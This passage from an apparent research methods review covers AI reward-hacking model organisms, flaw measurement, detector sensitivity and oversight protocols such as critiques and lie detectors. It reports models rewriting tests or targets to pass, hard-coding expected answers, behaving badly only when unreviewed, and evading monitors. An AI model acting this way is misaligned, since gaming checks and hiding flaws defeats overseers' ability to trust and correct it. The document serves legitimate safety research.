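*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much seeding a policy needs. The policy must combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. It submits one file with its solution and another with the test that checks the solution. It can cheat by changing the target in the solution file or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The true score comes from the original puzzle.

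When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train eight models directly on the test result, only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. All these solutions passed the submitted test, but 1.2% did so by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, now cheated in 80% to 90% of cases at their peak. Llama-3.1-8B still almost never cheated. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its cheating rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, so those examples appear to have caused the cheating.

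Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating examples in a set of 2,000. Smaller shares delayed the cheating, but the effect on its final rate depended on the model. Llama-3.2-3B ended at about 80% whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%. Qwen2.5-3B ended at about 19% with the smallest share and around 50% with the larger ones.

A model can know about a trick without using it. In Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned four models on about 70,000 invented documents describing three ways to cheat on programming tests. The models then mentioned these tricks in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% before, but rarely used the tricks unless encouraged to. During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned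 to cheat, while neither GPT-OSS model did. Harder programming problems made cheating more consistent in these experiments too.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found a similar gap between ability and habit. The non-profit research group built programming tasks with 26 kinds of loophole, but Qwen 3 models learned to exploit them very slowly, if at all. The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for loopholes, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each exploited about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS exploited about 25%, but Qwen exploited less than 5%. Researchers therefore need to measure how often a pattern occurs with the same prompts they will use in training.

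Indirect estimates of very rare behaviour can't always replace this sampling. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* started a model's reasoning with text that encouraged an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, this method underestimated the true exploit rate by factors of several hundred to about 100,000. The trend in the estimates predicted which exploits would emerge, but mainly by distinguishing a model fine-tuned to exploit from two that were not. The experiment used no reinforcement learning.

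With graded rewards, the size of the extra reward matters as well as its frequency. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a small single-seed study, reports seven attempts to make a policy exploit a flawed score in the word game Wordle. At first, exploiting the score earned only 0.03 to 0.04 more than playing well. Raising the difference to about 1.2 led to some exploitation during training, but this had stopped by the end, even without a KL penalty.

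Seeding makes an experiment less realistic because the researchers supply behaviour the policy would otherwise have to find. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, the seeded patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The cheating examples that made up 1.2% of Khalifa and colleagues' data are more natural, since o4-mini had cheated without being told to. But even a small amount of seeding may affect which exploit the policy learns. Khalifa and colleagues' seeded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test, while the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without seeding, always changed the target. This comparison is less certain because the models differ in size.

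Seeding is also a form of imitation, so it could leave the kind of internal traces that Minder and colleagues found in models taught a flaw directly. Seeding with invented documents also made two of Golechha and colleagues' four models score worse on misalignment tests before any reinforcement learning. It makes sense to use the lowest dose that gives enough exposure.

### Confirming the flaw

Even a good forecast doesn't prove that the finished model has the flaw, so confirmation should begin by measuring how often the flaw appears in answers to new questions, as judged by the reference evaluator. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) set two requirements in advance for models from AuditBench. A model had to show its behaviour in more than 50% of answers to prompts designed to trigger it. The lower end of the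 95% confidence interval for the difference from the original model also had to exceed 20 percentage points.

Only 7 of the 13 models they checked passed. The failures included the models meant to flatter users, promote themselves and favour Russian interests. AuditBench's own test was much easier to pass, because a model only had to show its behaviour more than the original did. An audit of a model that rarely shows its supposed flaw could fail for reasons that have little to do with the audit. But a 50% threshold would exclude weak flaws that researchers may want for testing an audit's sensitivity.

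Researchers shouldn't use the same answers both to select a model and to confirm its flaw, because some models pass partly by chance. In the Wordle study, a model passed only if its flawed score rose and its true score fell. One model passed but failed when the author repeated the test, so the author withdrew it. The choice of true score also matters. Another model solved 64.5% of games, up from 53.0%, so a count of solved games would have shown only an improvement. But the model took so many more turns that its true score, which rewards faster solutions, fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

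### Matched inputs

A high rate of accepted errors still doesn't show that the policy is exploiting the judge. EleutherAI found that many apparent hacks were honest attempts at a correct program that had bugs but happened to pass weak tests. Researchers can distinguish exploitation from honest mistakes by comparing matched inputs on which the weakness does and doesn't give an advantage, as Helff and colleagues did with their renamed trains.

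Researchers can also remove the opportunity to exploit the flaw before the policy answers. For instance, they could give the models in Countdown-Code the same puzzles with a test file that the models cannot edit. A model that now solves the puzzles has kept its ability and was using the exploit as a shortcut. If a model instead fails about as often as before, it may have lost the ability or never had it, and researchers need the controls to tell which.

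The matched inputs should be equally difficult, and the model should use the same reasoning effort on both. Across the models Helff and colleagues tested, 458 shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 in the easier half. GPT-5-mini took 0, 32 and 84 shortcuts at low, medium and high reasoning effort. A test with easy questions or little reasoning could therefore miss a flaw.

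Whether a model shows the flaw it learned can depend on the prompt. Khalifa and colleagues trained two models with an instruction that described the loophole and how to use it. The models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the instruction and hardly ever without it. Researchers should therefore test a variant both with its training prompt and with the prompts that auditors will use.

### Searching for unplanned flaws

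Measuring only the planned flaw would miss anything else the policy learned. After building the first version of AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model search 11,060 audit transcripts for other odd behaviour. Some models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's next message. This happened in about 20% of the transcripts, nearly all from models given one kind of training to resist confessing.

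The cause was a mistake in the training data, where on average 11.2% of examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. Correcting the data and retraining the models reduced the share of affected answers in the worst case from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. The researchers could not reliably reproduce the other behaviours the search had flagged, so it is worth sampling new answers before treating a single strange transcript as evidence of a flaw.

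The search should include tasks unlike those used in training. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before training to 38% at the end. The models also cheated in a different way on these problems. They wrote programs that returned the visible tests' expected answers, so a search for rewritten test files would have missed the cheating.

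Each suspicious behaviour then needs the same comparison with the controls as the planned flaw. For a seeded variant, Control 3 in the sample specification is the most useful because it has the same seeding but an undegraded judge. Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models in the same environments with the loopholes closed. One of these controls became slightly more misaligned, which made the apparent effect of cheating less certain.

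### Labelling the variants

As in the sample specification, the label should describe what the finished model does, with the judge's weakness recorded separately. Otherwise an auditor who correctly reports an unexpected flaw could be marked wrong.

| Result | Label |
|---|---|
| The planned flaw is well above its rate in every control | Planned flaw |
| The policy exploits a different mistake | Name of the actual flaw, with the planned one marked as absent |
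| One flaw appears first and another replaces it | The final flaw; a saved earlier copy counts as a separate variant |
| Answers get worse, but the policy does not exploit the judge | Weakened |
| The judge often rewarded the pattern, but it did not spread | Resistant |
| The policy rarely produced the pattern, or the extra reward was too small to matter | Untested |

The last label comes from *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026), which notes that a lack of exploitation means little if the incentive barely affected training. Training logs can usually show whether a policy was untested or resistant. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exploitation followed several hundred rewarded examples, so a policy rewarded for the pattern only 20 times in a similar run would count as untested. One of their runs had a top exposure of 2.74 and still showed no exploitation, which makes it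 a better candidate for resistance.

A model that appears to have learned nothing could still have a flaw that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish these models from controls. They then fine-tuned a copy of each model on obvious examples of the behaviour, updating only a small fraction of its parameters. When they updated 5% of the parameters, every model with a hidden flaw showed the behaviour more strongly than its control. Researchers who suspect a variant has a hidden flaw could run this test on a copy before labelling the variant resistant or untested. They need to know which behaviour to look for, so the test cannot rule out a flaw that nobody thought to check for.

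## Grading the weakness and measuring how sensitive a detector is

An audit that catches a strongly flawed variant may miss a milder version of the same flaw. A short conversation is enough to detect a model that praises itself in nearly every answer, but it may not be enough if the model does so in one answer out of 50. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found the hidden objective of a single model. This result doesn't show how much weaker the flaw could have been before those three teams missed it too.

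To measure how sensitive a detector is, researchers need variants with the same flaw at different strengths. *CleanScore* (2026) does something similar for a benchmark audit that checks whether a model does better on the published form of a question than on other forms. The researchers tested the audit by planting advantages of known size in the data. With 100 questions, the audit never detected an advantage of ten percentage points or less, and it detected a 20-point advantage only 4% of the time. If an audit that small finds nothing, that is very weak evidence that the model has no advantage.

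### Five ways to make a milder flaw

| Method | What researchers change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus size | The points a judge adds for a feature | The bonus may affect when the flaw appears more than how strong it becomes |
| Share of inputs affected | How many questions the judge misgrades | Below a certain share, the policy may not learn the flaw at all |
| Judge size | The number of parameters in the judge | A different judge also makes different mistakes |
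| Saved checkpoints | The training step at which they copy the policy | Some flaws spread within a few steps |
| Weight interpolation | The mix of original and trained weights | The flaw may not fade evenly |

Researchers can set the dose, meaning the strength of the judge's weakness, by changing the bonus size, the share of affected inputs or the judge's size. They can also leave the judge unchanged and use checkpoints or interpolation to get milder versions of one trained model. A third option is to vary how often the starting policy shows a pattern, as Lyu and colleagues did with seeding doses of 0.3% to 4%.

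Judge size gives the least precise control over how weak a judge is. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, judges of about the same size but from different families differed widely in how easily the policy fooled them.

### Why the flaw is not proportional to the dose

The simple model of training used earlier for ignored qualities, which tilts a policy towards answers with a high reward, shows why doubling the dose need not double the flaw. If answers with and without a feature are otherwise equally good, a bonus α changes the odds of the feature as follows:

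odds after training = odds before training × exp(βα)

Suppose that 1% of answers have the feature at the start and that the strength of training, β, is 8.

| Bonus α | Answers with the feature after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.75 | 80% |
| 1 | 97% |

Raising the bonus from 0.25 to 0.5 makes the feature five times as common, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 makes it only about a fifth more common.

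Real training can have a sharper threshold. Under GRPO, a trick can take over if the judge accepts it slightly more often than the policy's other answers, and it fades if the judge accepts it slightly less often. For instance, in the "python" experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the policies stopped exploiting the word once the judge accepted it only half the time.

Runs of the same recipe can also differ by chance. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports five runs of one recipe, in which Gemma-3-12B served as both policy and judge. In three runs, the judge's false positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. The other two showed no significant inflation of the judge's scores.

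The point at which a model starts hacking also varies between runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and defined onset as the first step at which half the answers were hacks. When they used five runs of a recipe to estimate the median onset in five others, they were off by 23.5% on average. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model was off by 11.3%, so it could help researchers decide when to save checkpoints. Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of answers per problem also moved the onset, even with the same starting policy.

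### Varying the bonus in CHERRL

Wang and colleagues tried three bonus sizes in two of their CHERRL settings, the lexical bias on medical questions and the format bias on instruction following. As before, prevalence counts only high-scoring answers.

| Setting | Bonus α | Onset step (range across thresholds) | Step at 20% prevalence | Step at higher prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.3 | 133 (133–141) | 139 | 168 (60%) |
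| HealthBench, lexical | 0.5 | 91 (91–95) | 93 | 111 (60%) |
| HealthBench, lexical | 1.0 | 70 (70–81) | 80 | 100 (60%) |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.3 | 316 (316 to over 360) | 171 | 311 (30%) |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.5 | 301 (301–443) | 171 | 311 (30%) |
| VerInstruct, format | 1.0 | 262 (262 to over 360) | 169 | 312 (30%) |

A larger bonus made the onset earlier in both settings but had little effect on how fast the feature spread afterwards. The format bias took 140 to 143 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the bonus. The lexical bias took 18 to 20 steps to go from 20% to 60% with the two larger bonuses and 29 steps with the smallest.

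For the lexical bias, the size of the bonus seems to control the strength of the flaw only if training stops early. At step 100, prevalence was below 20% with the smallest bonus, just under 40% with the middle one and 60% with the largest. By step 170, it had passed 60% with all three.

The format results also suggest that part of the shift in onset comes from how Wang and colleagues define onset. Prevalence reached 20% and 30% at almost the same steps for every bonus, yet the onset moved from step 316 to step 262. One of the onset thresholds is a score gap of 0.10, which requires 33% of answers to have the feature when α is 0.3 but only 10% when α is 1. If the thresholds were the same for every bonus, a larger bonus would give an earlier onset even if the feature spread identically.

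The prevalence measure also depends on the bonus. An answer with the feature needs a quality score of at least 0.69 to count as high-scoring when the bonus is 0.3, but can have any quality score when the bonus is 1. Counting the feature in all answers to the same questions is a safer way to compare doses.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that biases with lower odds ratios take longer to emerge at every bonus size. The evidence is thin, because they varied the bonus in only one setting per dataset. At bonuses of 0.3 and 1, the bias in the lexical setting had the lower odds ratio but emerged earlier.

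### Milder copies of a trained model

Researchers need to save checkpoints more often when the flaw spreads quickly. With the middle bonus, the lexical bias went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, so saving a checkpoint every 20 steps could miss all the levels in between. Later checkpoints have also had more training overall, so each one needs a clean control from the same step.

Interpolation can produce intermediate models after training has finished:

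W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ denotes the original weights and W₁ the trained ones. A q of 0 gives the original model and a q of 1 gives the variant. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used this method on models they had trained to give medical answers biased by a patient's age, gender or race. They had trained only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, so they could multiply the adapter's contribution by q.

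One model, taught to favour aggressive treatment for young patients, chose the biased answer 72% of the time at q = 1. Its rate stayed about the same (74% to 76%) down to q = 0.8 and fell below the researchers' threshold only at q = 0.6 or less. Removing a fifth of the weight change therefore made the model more like the original in other ways without reducing its bias.

A model halfway between the two may also be worse rather than milder. In experiments with reward models, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that small values of q substantially lowered performance, both on data like the training data and on other data.

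Interpolation can also change how visible a flaw is, because it restores abilities that training had damaged. Among the race-biased models that Wang, Bau and Wallace tested, those that kept more medical accuracy revealed more of the bias in their reasoning and activations. Among the gender-biased models, those that kept more general chat quality revealed less of it in their activations. A detector's success could therefore change along an interpolated series even if the bias stayed equally strong. These models learned their biases from examples, so it is uncertain whether flaws learned from a judge would fade in the same way.

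### What belongs on the horizontal axis

A graph of a detector's sensitivity should show the flaw measured in each variant on its horizontal axis, because the detector examines the variant, not the judge. If researchers plotted the dose for the five Gemma runs instead, a perfect detector would catch three models and appear to miss two.

Counting how many of each model's answers contain the flaw also gives researchers a common unit, which a bonus of 0.5, a judge with 3 billion parameters and a q of 0.8 don't have. Even two values of q aren't comparable if they come from different variants. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes this point about a related method that mixes two models' predictions instead of their weights, where the mixing coefficient is useful for comparing models along one path but not across paths. Different kinds of flaw still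 need separate curves, since inventing a test report in 10% of answers is not equivalent to self-praise in 10%.

Recording the dose is still useful because developers may know how often their judge errs but not what their model has learned. A second graph, with the dose on the horizontal axis, would show roughly how bad a judge can be before an audit starts missing the flaw the model learned. It should count variants that never learned the flaw separately from those that learned it but that the auditor missed.

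Researchers need enough answers from each variant to place it accurately on the axis. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) scores saved checkpoints on 72 questions, with one answer to each, and calls a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned. Five misaligned answers out of 72 give a rate of 6.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 15%. With 1,000 answers and a similar rate, the interval would be about 6% to 9%. Large errors in measuring the flaw mix mild and strong variants, which makes the detector's curve look flatter than it is.

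### Detection at low doses

Several studies have tested detectors on models trained with different shares of bad data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied models that give harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples, 6,000 in all. A grading model found mild misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the computer code was bad. An internal feature associated with toxic characters became substantially more active at 5% bad data, when the grader still scored misalignment at 0%.

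Exploratory tests on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed a similar gap. Strong language models acting as judges flagged few answers unless at least half of the training examples contained bad medical advice, but the Llama models' activations had already shifted at 5%.

At low doses, the judges may have overlooked misaligned answers, or there may have been none. In the second case, the internal signal reflects exposure to bad examples rather than a flaw in the model's behaviour. A more accurate reference evaluator could help distinguish these cases. The clean controls should also have had the same amount of fine-tuning on harmless data, because otherwise a detector might only detect that a model has been fine-tuned.

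In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained a monitor only on models whose fine-tuning data contained either 0% or 100% reward-hacking examples, then also tested it on models fine-tuned on mixtures. They compared its verdict on each answer with GPT-4o's. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

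| Share of reward-hacking examples | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

Only the Llama scores suggest that mild cases are harder to detect. But F1 also depends on how many answers are hacks. A useless monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.18 if 10% of answers were hacks and 0.95 if 90% were. Reporting the detection and false alarm rates separately at each level is therefore better.

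*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tested models trained on data in which only some problems had a loophole. Its detector, based on how much reasoning a model needs, consistently beat a monitor that read the model's reasoning. In mathematics, the tests began only after the hacking model's reward had overtaken that of a model that didn't hack, so they missed the earliest stage of hacking.

### A worked detection curve

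Suppose researchers train 100 variants independently against judges that favour self-praise. They measure self-praise in 1,000 answers from each variant and find 20 variants close to each of five levels of self-praise. An auditor who doesn't know which models are flawed examines each variant and each of 20 clean controls once, and decides whether each model has the flaw. The results below are invented.

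| Answers with the flaw | Variants detected | Detection rate | 95% interval | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean controls | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0–14% (one-sided) | – |
| 2.5% | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1–24% | 5% |
| 5% | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8–42% | 18% |
| 10% | 9 of 20 | 45% | 26–66% | 48% |
| 20% | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% | 80% |
| 40% | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76–99% | 94% |

The fitted curve is logistic. If f is the percentage of answers with the flaw and P is the probability of detection, then

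ln(P / (1 − P)) = −0.076 + 1.435 × log₂(f / 10)

Each doubling of the flaw multiplies the odds of detection by e^1.435 ≈ 4.2. To find the level that the auditor catches half the time, set P to 0.5. The left side becomes zero, so

f = 10 × 2^(0.076 / 1.435) ≈ 10.4%

For a detection rate of 90%, the left side is ln 9 ≈ 2.197, so

f = 10 × 2^(2.273 / 1.435) ≈ 30%

The approximate 95% intervals are 8% to 13% for the level caught half the time and 19% to 48% for the level caught 90% of the time. The audit misses about four in five variants with the flaw in 5% of their answers, but it would have looked almost perfect if the researchers had tested only the most strongly flawed variants. A reader who recognized every flawed answer could catch half the variants at the 10.4% level by reading six or seven answers from each, so an auditor who read hundreds to do the same is overlooking most of the evidence.

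None of the 20 clean controls produced a false alarm, but the true false alarm rate could still be nearly 14%. At a rate of 13.9%, the chance of no false alarms in 20 controls would be (1 − 0.139)^20 ≈ 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, researchers would need 59 clean controls without a false alarm. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used a much larger comparison group of 171 genuine models to choose a threshold with a 10% false alarm rate for its detector of deliberate underperformance.

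This uncertainty matters most for mild flaws. The single detection at 2.5% could easily be a false alarm. Even four detections at 5%, against none among the controls, are weak evidence, because if the auditor couldn't tell the groups apart, all four alarms would still fall on flawed variants about 5% of the time. If the controls do produce false alarms at some rate c, the curve should level off at c instead of zero:

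P = c + (1 − c) × logistic curve

### Why many transcripts from one variant are not independent tests

Auditing 1,000 transcripts from one variant shows how easy that variant is to catch, but others with the same rate of the flaw may be easier or harder. In their medical experiments, Wang, Bau and Wallace found that the bias appeared much more often in some models' written reasoning than in others'. An auditor without access to the models' activations tended to identify the bias better when it appeared more often (a correlation of 0.79). If the bias appears openly in a variant's reasoning, most of its transcripts will be easy to flag.

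Let r be the correlation between results from the same variant. Then m transcripts from it carry about as much information about variants in general as

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent tests. If r is 0.3, then 1,000 transcripts from one variant are worth only about 3.3 tests. One transcript from each of 20 variants is worth 20, and 50 from each are worth about 64. Extra transcripts do help, but training more variants usually helps more.

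Variants can also be related to one another. Checkpoints from the same run share a history, and so do interpolated copies of one model. Runs also share a history when they start from the same fine-tuned policy, as in the main experiments by Lyu and colleagues. Wang, Bau and Wallace audited 163 models three times each, but the 489 audits are not independent tests, because the models came from trying different training settings for just three biases.

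Researchers who cannot do 100 training runs could save five checkpoints from each of 20 runs, choosing each checkpoint by its measured flaw. The detection rate at each level would still come from 20 separately trained models, but the levels would no longer be independent. The researchers should therefore calculate intervals for the fitted curve by resampling whole runs with all their checkpoints, much as Lyu and colleagues resampled whole runs instead of individual patterns.

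## Scoring oversight methods on the finished models

Auditing a finished variant can reveal its flaw only after the policy has learned it. Other oversight methods act during training, by helping the judge grade or by penalizing suspicious answers. In a detection test, researchers give an assessor a finished variant or its training log and ask whether something is wrong. In a prevention test, they train a new policy with both the weak judge and the oversight method, then check whether the flaw still appears.

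A good result in one test doesn't guarantee one in the other. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it prevented reward hacking, because policies learned to evade the monitor.

### Measures for each test

| Test | Measure | What researchers calculate |
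|---|---|---|
| Detection | Detection rate | Share of flawed variants that the assessor flags |
| Detection | False alarm rate | Share of clean controls that the assessor flags |
| Detection | Correct identification | Share of flawed variants whose actual flaw the assessor names |
| Detection | Delay | Step of the first alarm minus the step of onset |
| Prevention | Runs with the flaw | Share of training runs in which the policy still learns it |
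| Prevention | True score | The reference evaluator's average score for the finished policy |
| Prevention | Score gap | The judge's average score minus the reference evaluator's, for the same answers |
| Prevention | Postponement | Onset with the oversight method minus onset without it |

Researchers need to write down beforehand what counts as a correct identification. An assessor who says "reward hacking" about every model would never miss a flawed variant but would not help anyone fix one.

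In a prevention test, a monitor that punishes nearly everything can stop a policy from learning the task as well as from hacking, so Wong and colleagues report two results. They train each policy ten times and count the runs in which exploits outnumber correct answers or the answers degenerate. They also close the loophole and measure how well the finished policy performs the task. For comparison, they use the policy before training, a policy trained with the loophole but no monitor, and a policy trained without the loophole.

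Changes that have little to do with oversight can also delay the onset of the flaw. Deng and colleagues delayed it by 96.6% by using their simulator to choose the order of training problems and identify risky ones. They also found that generating more answers per problem brought onset forward. An oversight method that happens to need fewer answers per problem would therefore get undeserved credit unless the comparison runs use the same number. Researchers also need several runs both with the oversight method and without it. Runs that never develop the flaw have no onset, so researchers should count them separately.

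### Three flawed judges and three protocols

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (April 2025) uses the game CodeNames for a prevention test with exact true scores. Each game has six good words and four bad ones, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy gives the clue. The judge is a program that repeatedly checks which of two words is more similar to the clue. The researchers built three weakened versions of this judge. The negligent judge skips two bad words, the biased judge underrates two bad words, and the lazy judge skips two good words and so tends to underrate clues.

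They trained policies under three protocols:

- In the plain protocol, the judge works out the score alone.
- In consultancy, the policy also lists the good words it expects the guesser to pick, called targets. The judge only decides whether the guesser will pick them all. It no longer has to go through the good words, so laziness doesn't matter.
- In the critique protocol, a second model, trained alongside the policy, claims that some bad word will come before one of the targets. It makes three such claims, and the judge decides whether any is valid. The judge no longer has to search for bad words either, so negligence doesn't matter.

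The judge still compares the words itself in all three protocols, so neither form of help corrects a biased comparison.

The researchers then repeated the training with an added incentive to fool the judge. The policy earned extra reward when the judge gave it a high score and an unflawed reference judge gave it a low one, and its reward stayed the same whenever the two agreed. This incentive makes it less likely that a protocol looks safe only because the policy happened not to find its weakness.

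The table gives results on 4,096 random games. Where there are two figures, the first is without the incentive and the second is with it at a strength of 0.75.

| Protocol | Judge | True score | Judge's score | Reference score | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Unflawed | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 100% |
| Plain | Lazy | 3.06 → 2.71 | 2.40 → 2.30 | 3.06 → 2.71 | 49% → 66% |
| Plain | Negligent | 2.78 → 1.73 | 4.22 → 4.00 | 2.78 → 1.73 | 43% → 25% |
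| Plain | Biased | 2.69 → 1.46 | 4.26 → 3.94 | 2.69 → 1.46 | 41% → 22% |
| Consultancy | Unflawed or lazy | 3.11 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 100% |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.10 → 2.04 | 0.83 → 0.57 | 71% → 67% |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 → 2.38 | 2.14 → 2.12 | 0.88 → 0.60 | 71% → 65% |
| Critiques | Unflawed, lazy or negligent | 2.95 → 2.87 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 91% → 91% |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 → 2.40 | 1.90 → 2.12 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 72% → 65% |

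In consultancy and critiques, the judge's score is the number of targets if the judge accepts the list and zero otherwise. This score is on a different scale from the true score, so the relevant gap is between the judge's score and the reference score. With critiques and a negligent judge, this gap is 0.54. The policy had learned to list either no targets or all six, so the gap corresponds to the judge wrongly accepting a list in about 9% of games. With a biased judge, the gap is 1.68, which corresponds to about 28% of games.

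The gap between the judge's rating and the policy's actual performance is not enough alone to score an oversight method. Under the plain protocol, the lazy judge at first underrated the policy by 0.66 words. The incentive reduced this to 0.41 and made the verdicts more accurate, but only because the policy got worse, which brought its performance closer to the judge's low rating.

### What the critiques repaired

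Critiques completely removed the effect of negligence, as the design implies. The researchers confirmed this by starting the duplicate runs and finding that the first few steps were identical.

How much the repair helped the policy depended on the incentive. With a negligent judge, critiques raised the true score from 2.78 to 2.95 without the incentive and from 1.73 to 2.87 with it. A test without the incentive would have made the critic look barely worth using. With a milder negligent judge, which skips one bad word, an incentive of half the strength lowered the true score by about 0.65 under the plain protocol, but lowered the judge's score by only about 0.05.

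Even with a sound judge, training with critiques produced a lower true score than the plain protocol (2.95 compared with 3.29), despite taking twice as many training steps and requiring a second model to be trained. However, the judge made fewer comparisons per clue, averaging 2.25 with critiques, 4.52 with consultancy and 8.96 under the plain protocol.

The effect on bias is clearest in a version of the experiment that used a search program instead of a trained policy. The program sampled eight clues and chose the one with the highest reward. The table shows the true scores of the clues it chose.

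| Judge | Plain | Critiques | Plain, with incentive | Critiques, with incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | 2.16 | 3.07 | 1.12 | 3.07 |
| Biased | 2.24 | 2.25 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

The critic corrected the negligent judge but did not change the biased one. The results for the trained policies are less clear. With a biased judge and the incentive, the true score was 2.40 with critiques and 1.46 without. This difference may not be due to the critiques, because consultancy, which has no critic, scored 2.38. The protocols also scale their rewards differently, so an incentive of 0.75 may not put the same pressure on each policy.

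Each row for the trained policies comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The game also favours critics. A reader of the study pointed out that the best possible critique always names the bad word that determines the true score, so a critic can't win with a persuasive objection to a good clue. Critics could do this in the debate training of Kenton and colleagues, where an opponent reduced hacking but a weakened judge often accepted the opponent's false accusations.

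Human judges introduce further errors. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was usually but not always right, then tested several simple protocols. They found no overall advantage, and recommend checking whether a protocol beats simply accepting the model's answer.

### Comparing protocols on one scale

The average accuracy of a judge can hide how much a protocol rewards honesty. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes the agent score difference, which compares how often the judge believes a truthful agent and a lying one:

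ASD = ln(probability of believing the truthful agent) − ln(probability of believing the lying agent)

Suppose a judge believes a truthful consultant 80% of the time and a lying one 60% of the time. If half the consultants lie, the judge's accuracy is (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 60%, and the ASD is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 ≈ 0.29. A more suspicious judge who believes the truthful consultant 40% of the time and the lying one 20% of the time is also 60% accurate, but the ASD is 0.69. A consultant rewarded by the logarithm of the judge's belief would have more reason to tell the truth to the suspicious judge. The ASD and accuracy are equivalent measures in debates where both sides argue at once, but not in consultancy, so the benchmark paper calls earlier comparisons between the two protocols mistaken.

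Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used another measure, the share of a trained policy's answers that are deceptive and escape the lie detector. Two simulated labellers produced their training data. When the detector missed a deceptive answer, a cheap labeller preferred it to the truthful one about 73% of the time. When the detector flagged the deceptive answer, an expensive labeller took over and preferred it only about 12% of the time.

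With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception after training fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. This measure is only informative alongside the false alarm rate, because a detector that flagged every answer would miss no lies. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector on different data from the policy, false alarms rose to impractical levels, so the expensive labeller would have to grade many truthful answers.

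### Finding the onset in a training log

Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, an environment for studying biased rubric scores. It supplies training logs with a known bias and an estimated onset, so it can also serve as a detection test. The researchers used it to test an agent that reads the logs. The agent had access to the training steps, prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the unbiased scores, the bonuses or the name of the bias. It could read samples from any step, run statistical checks, write Python programs and keep a list of hypotheses.

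They compared the agent with Claude Code, a general programming assistant, and with a simple monitor. The monitor read three answers, including their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and assessed each step separately. All results below use Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying model.

| Run | Reference onset (range) | Agent | Claude Code | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | No alarm |
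| HealthBench, lexical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | No alarm |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
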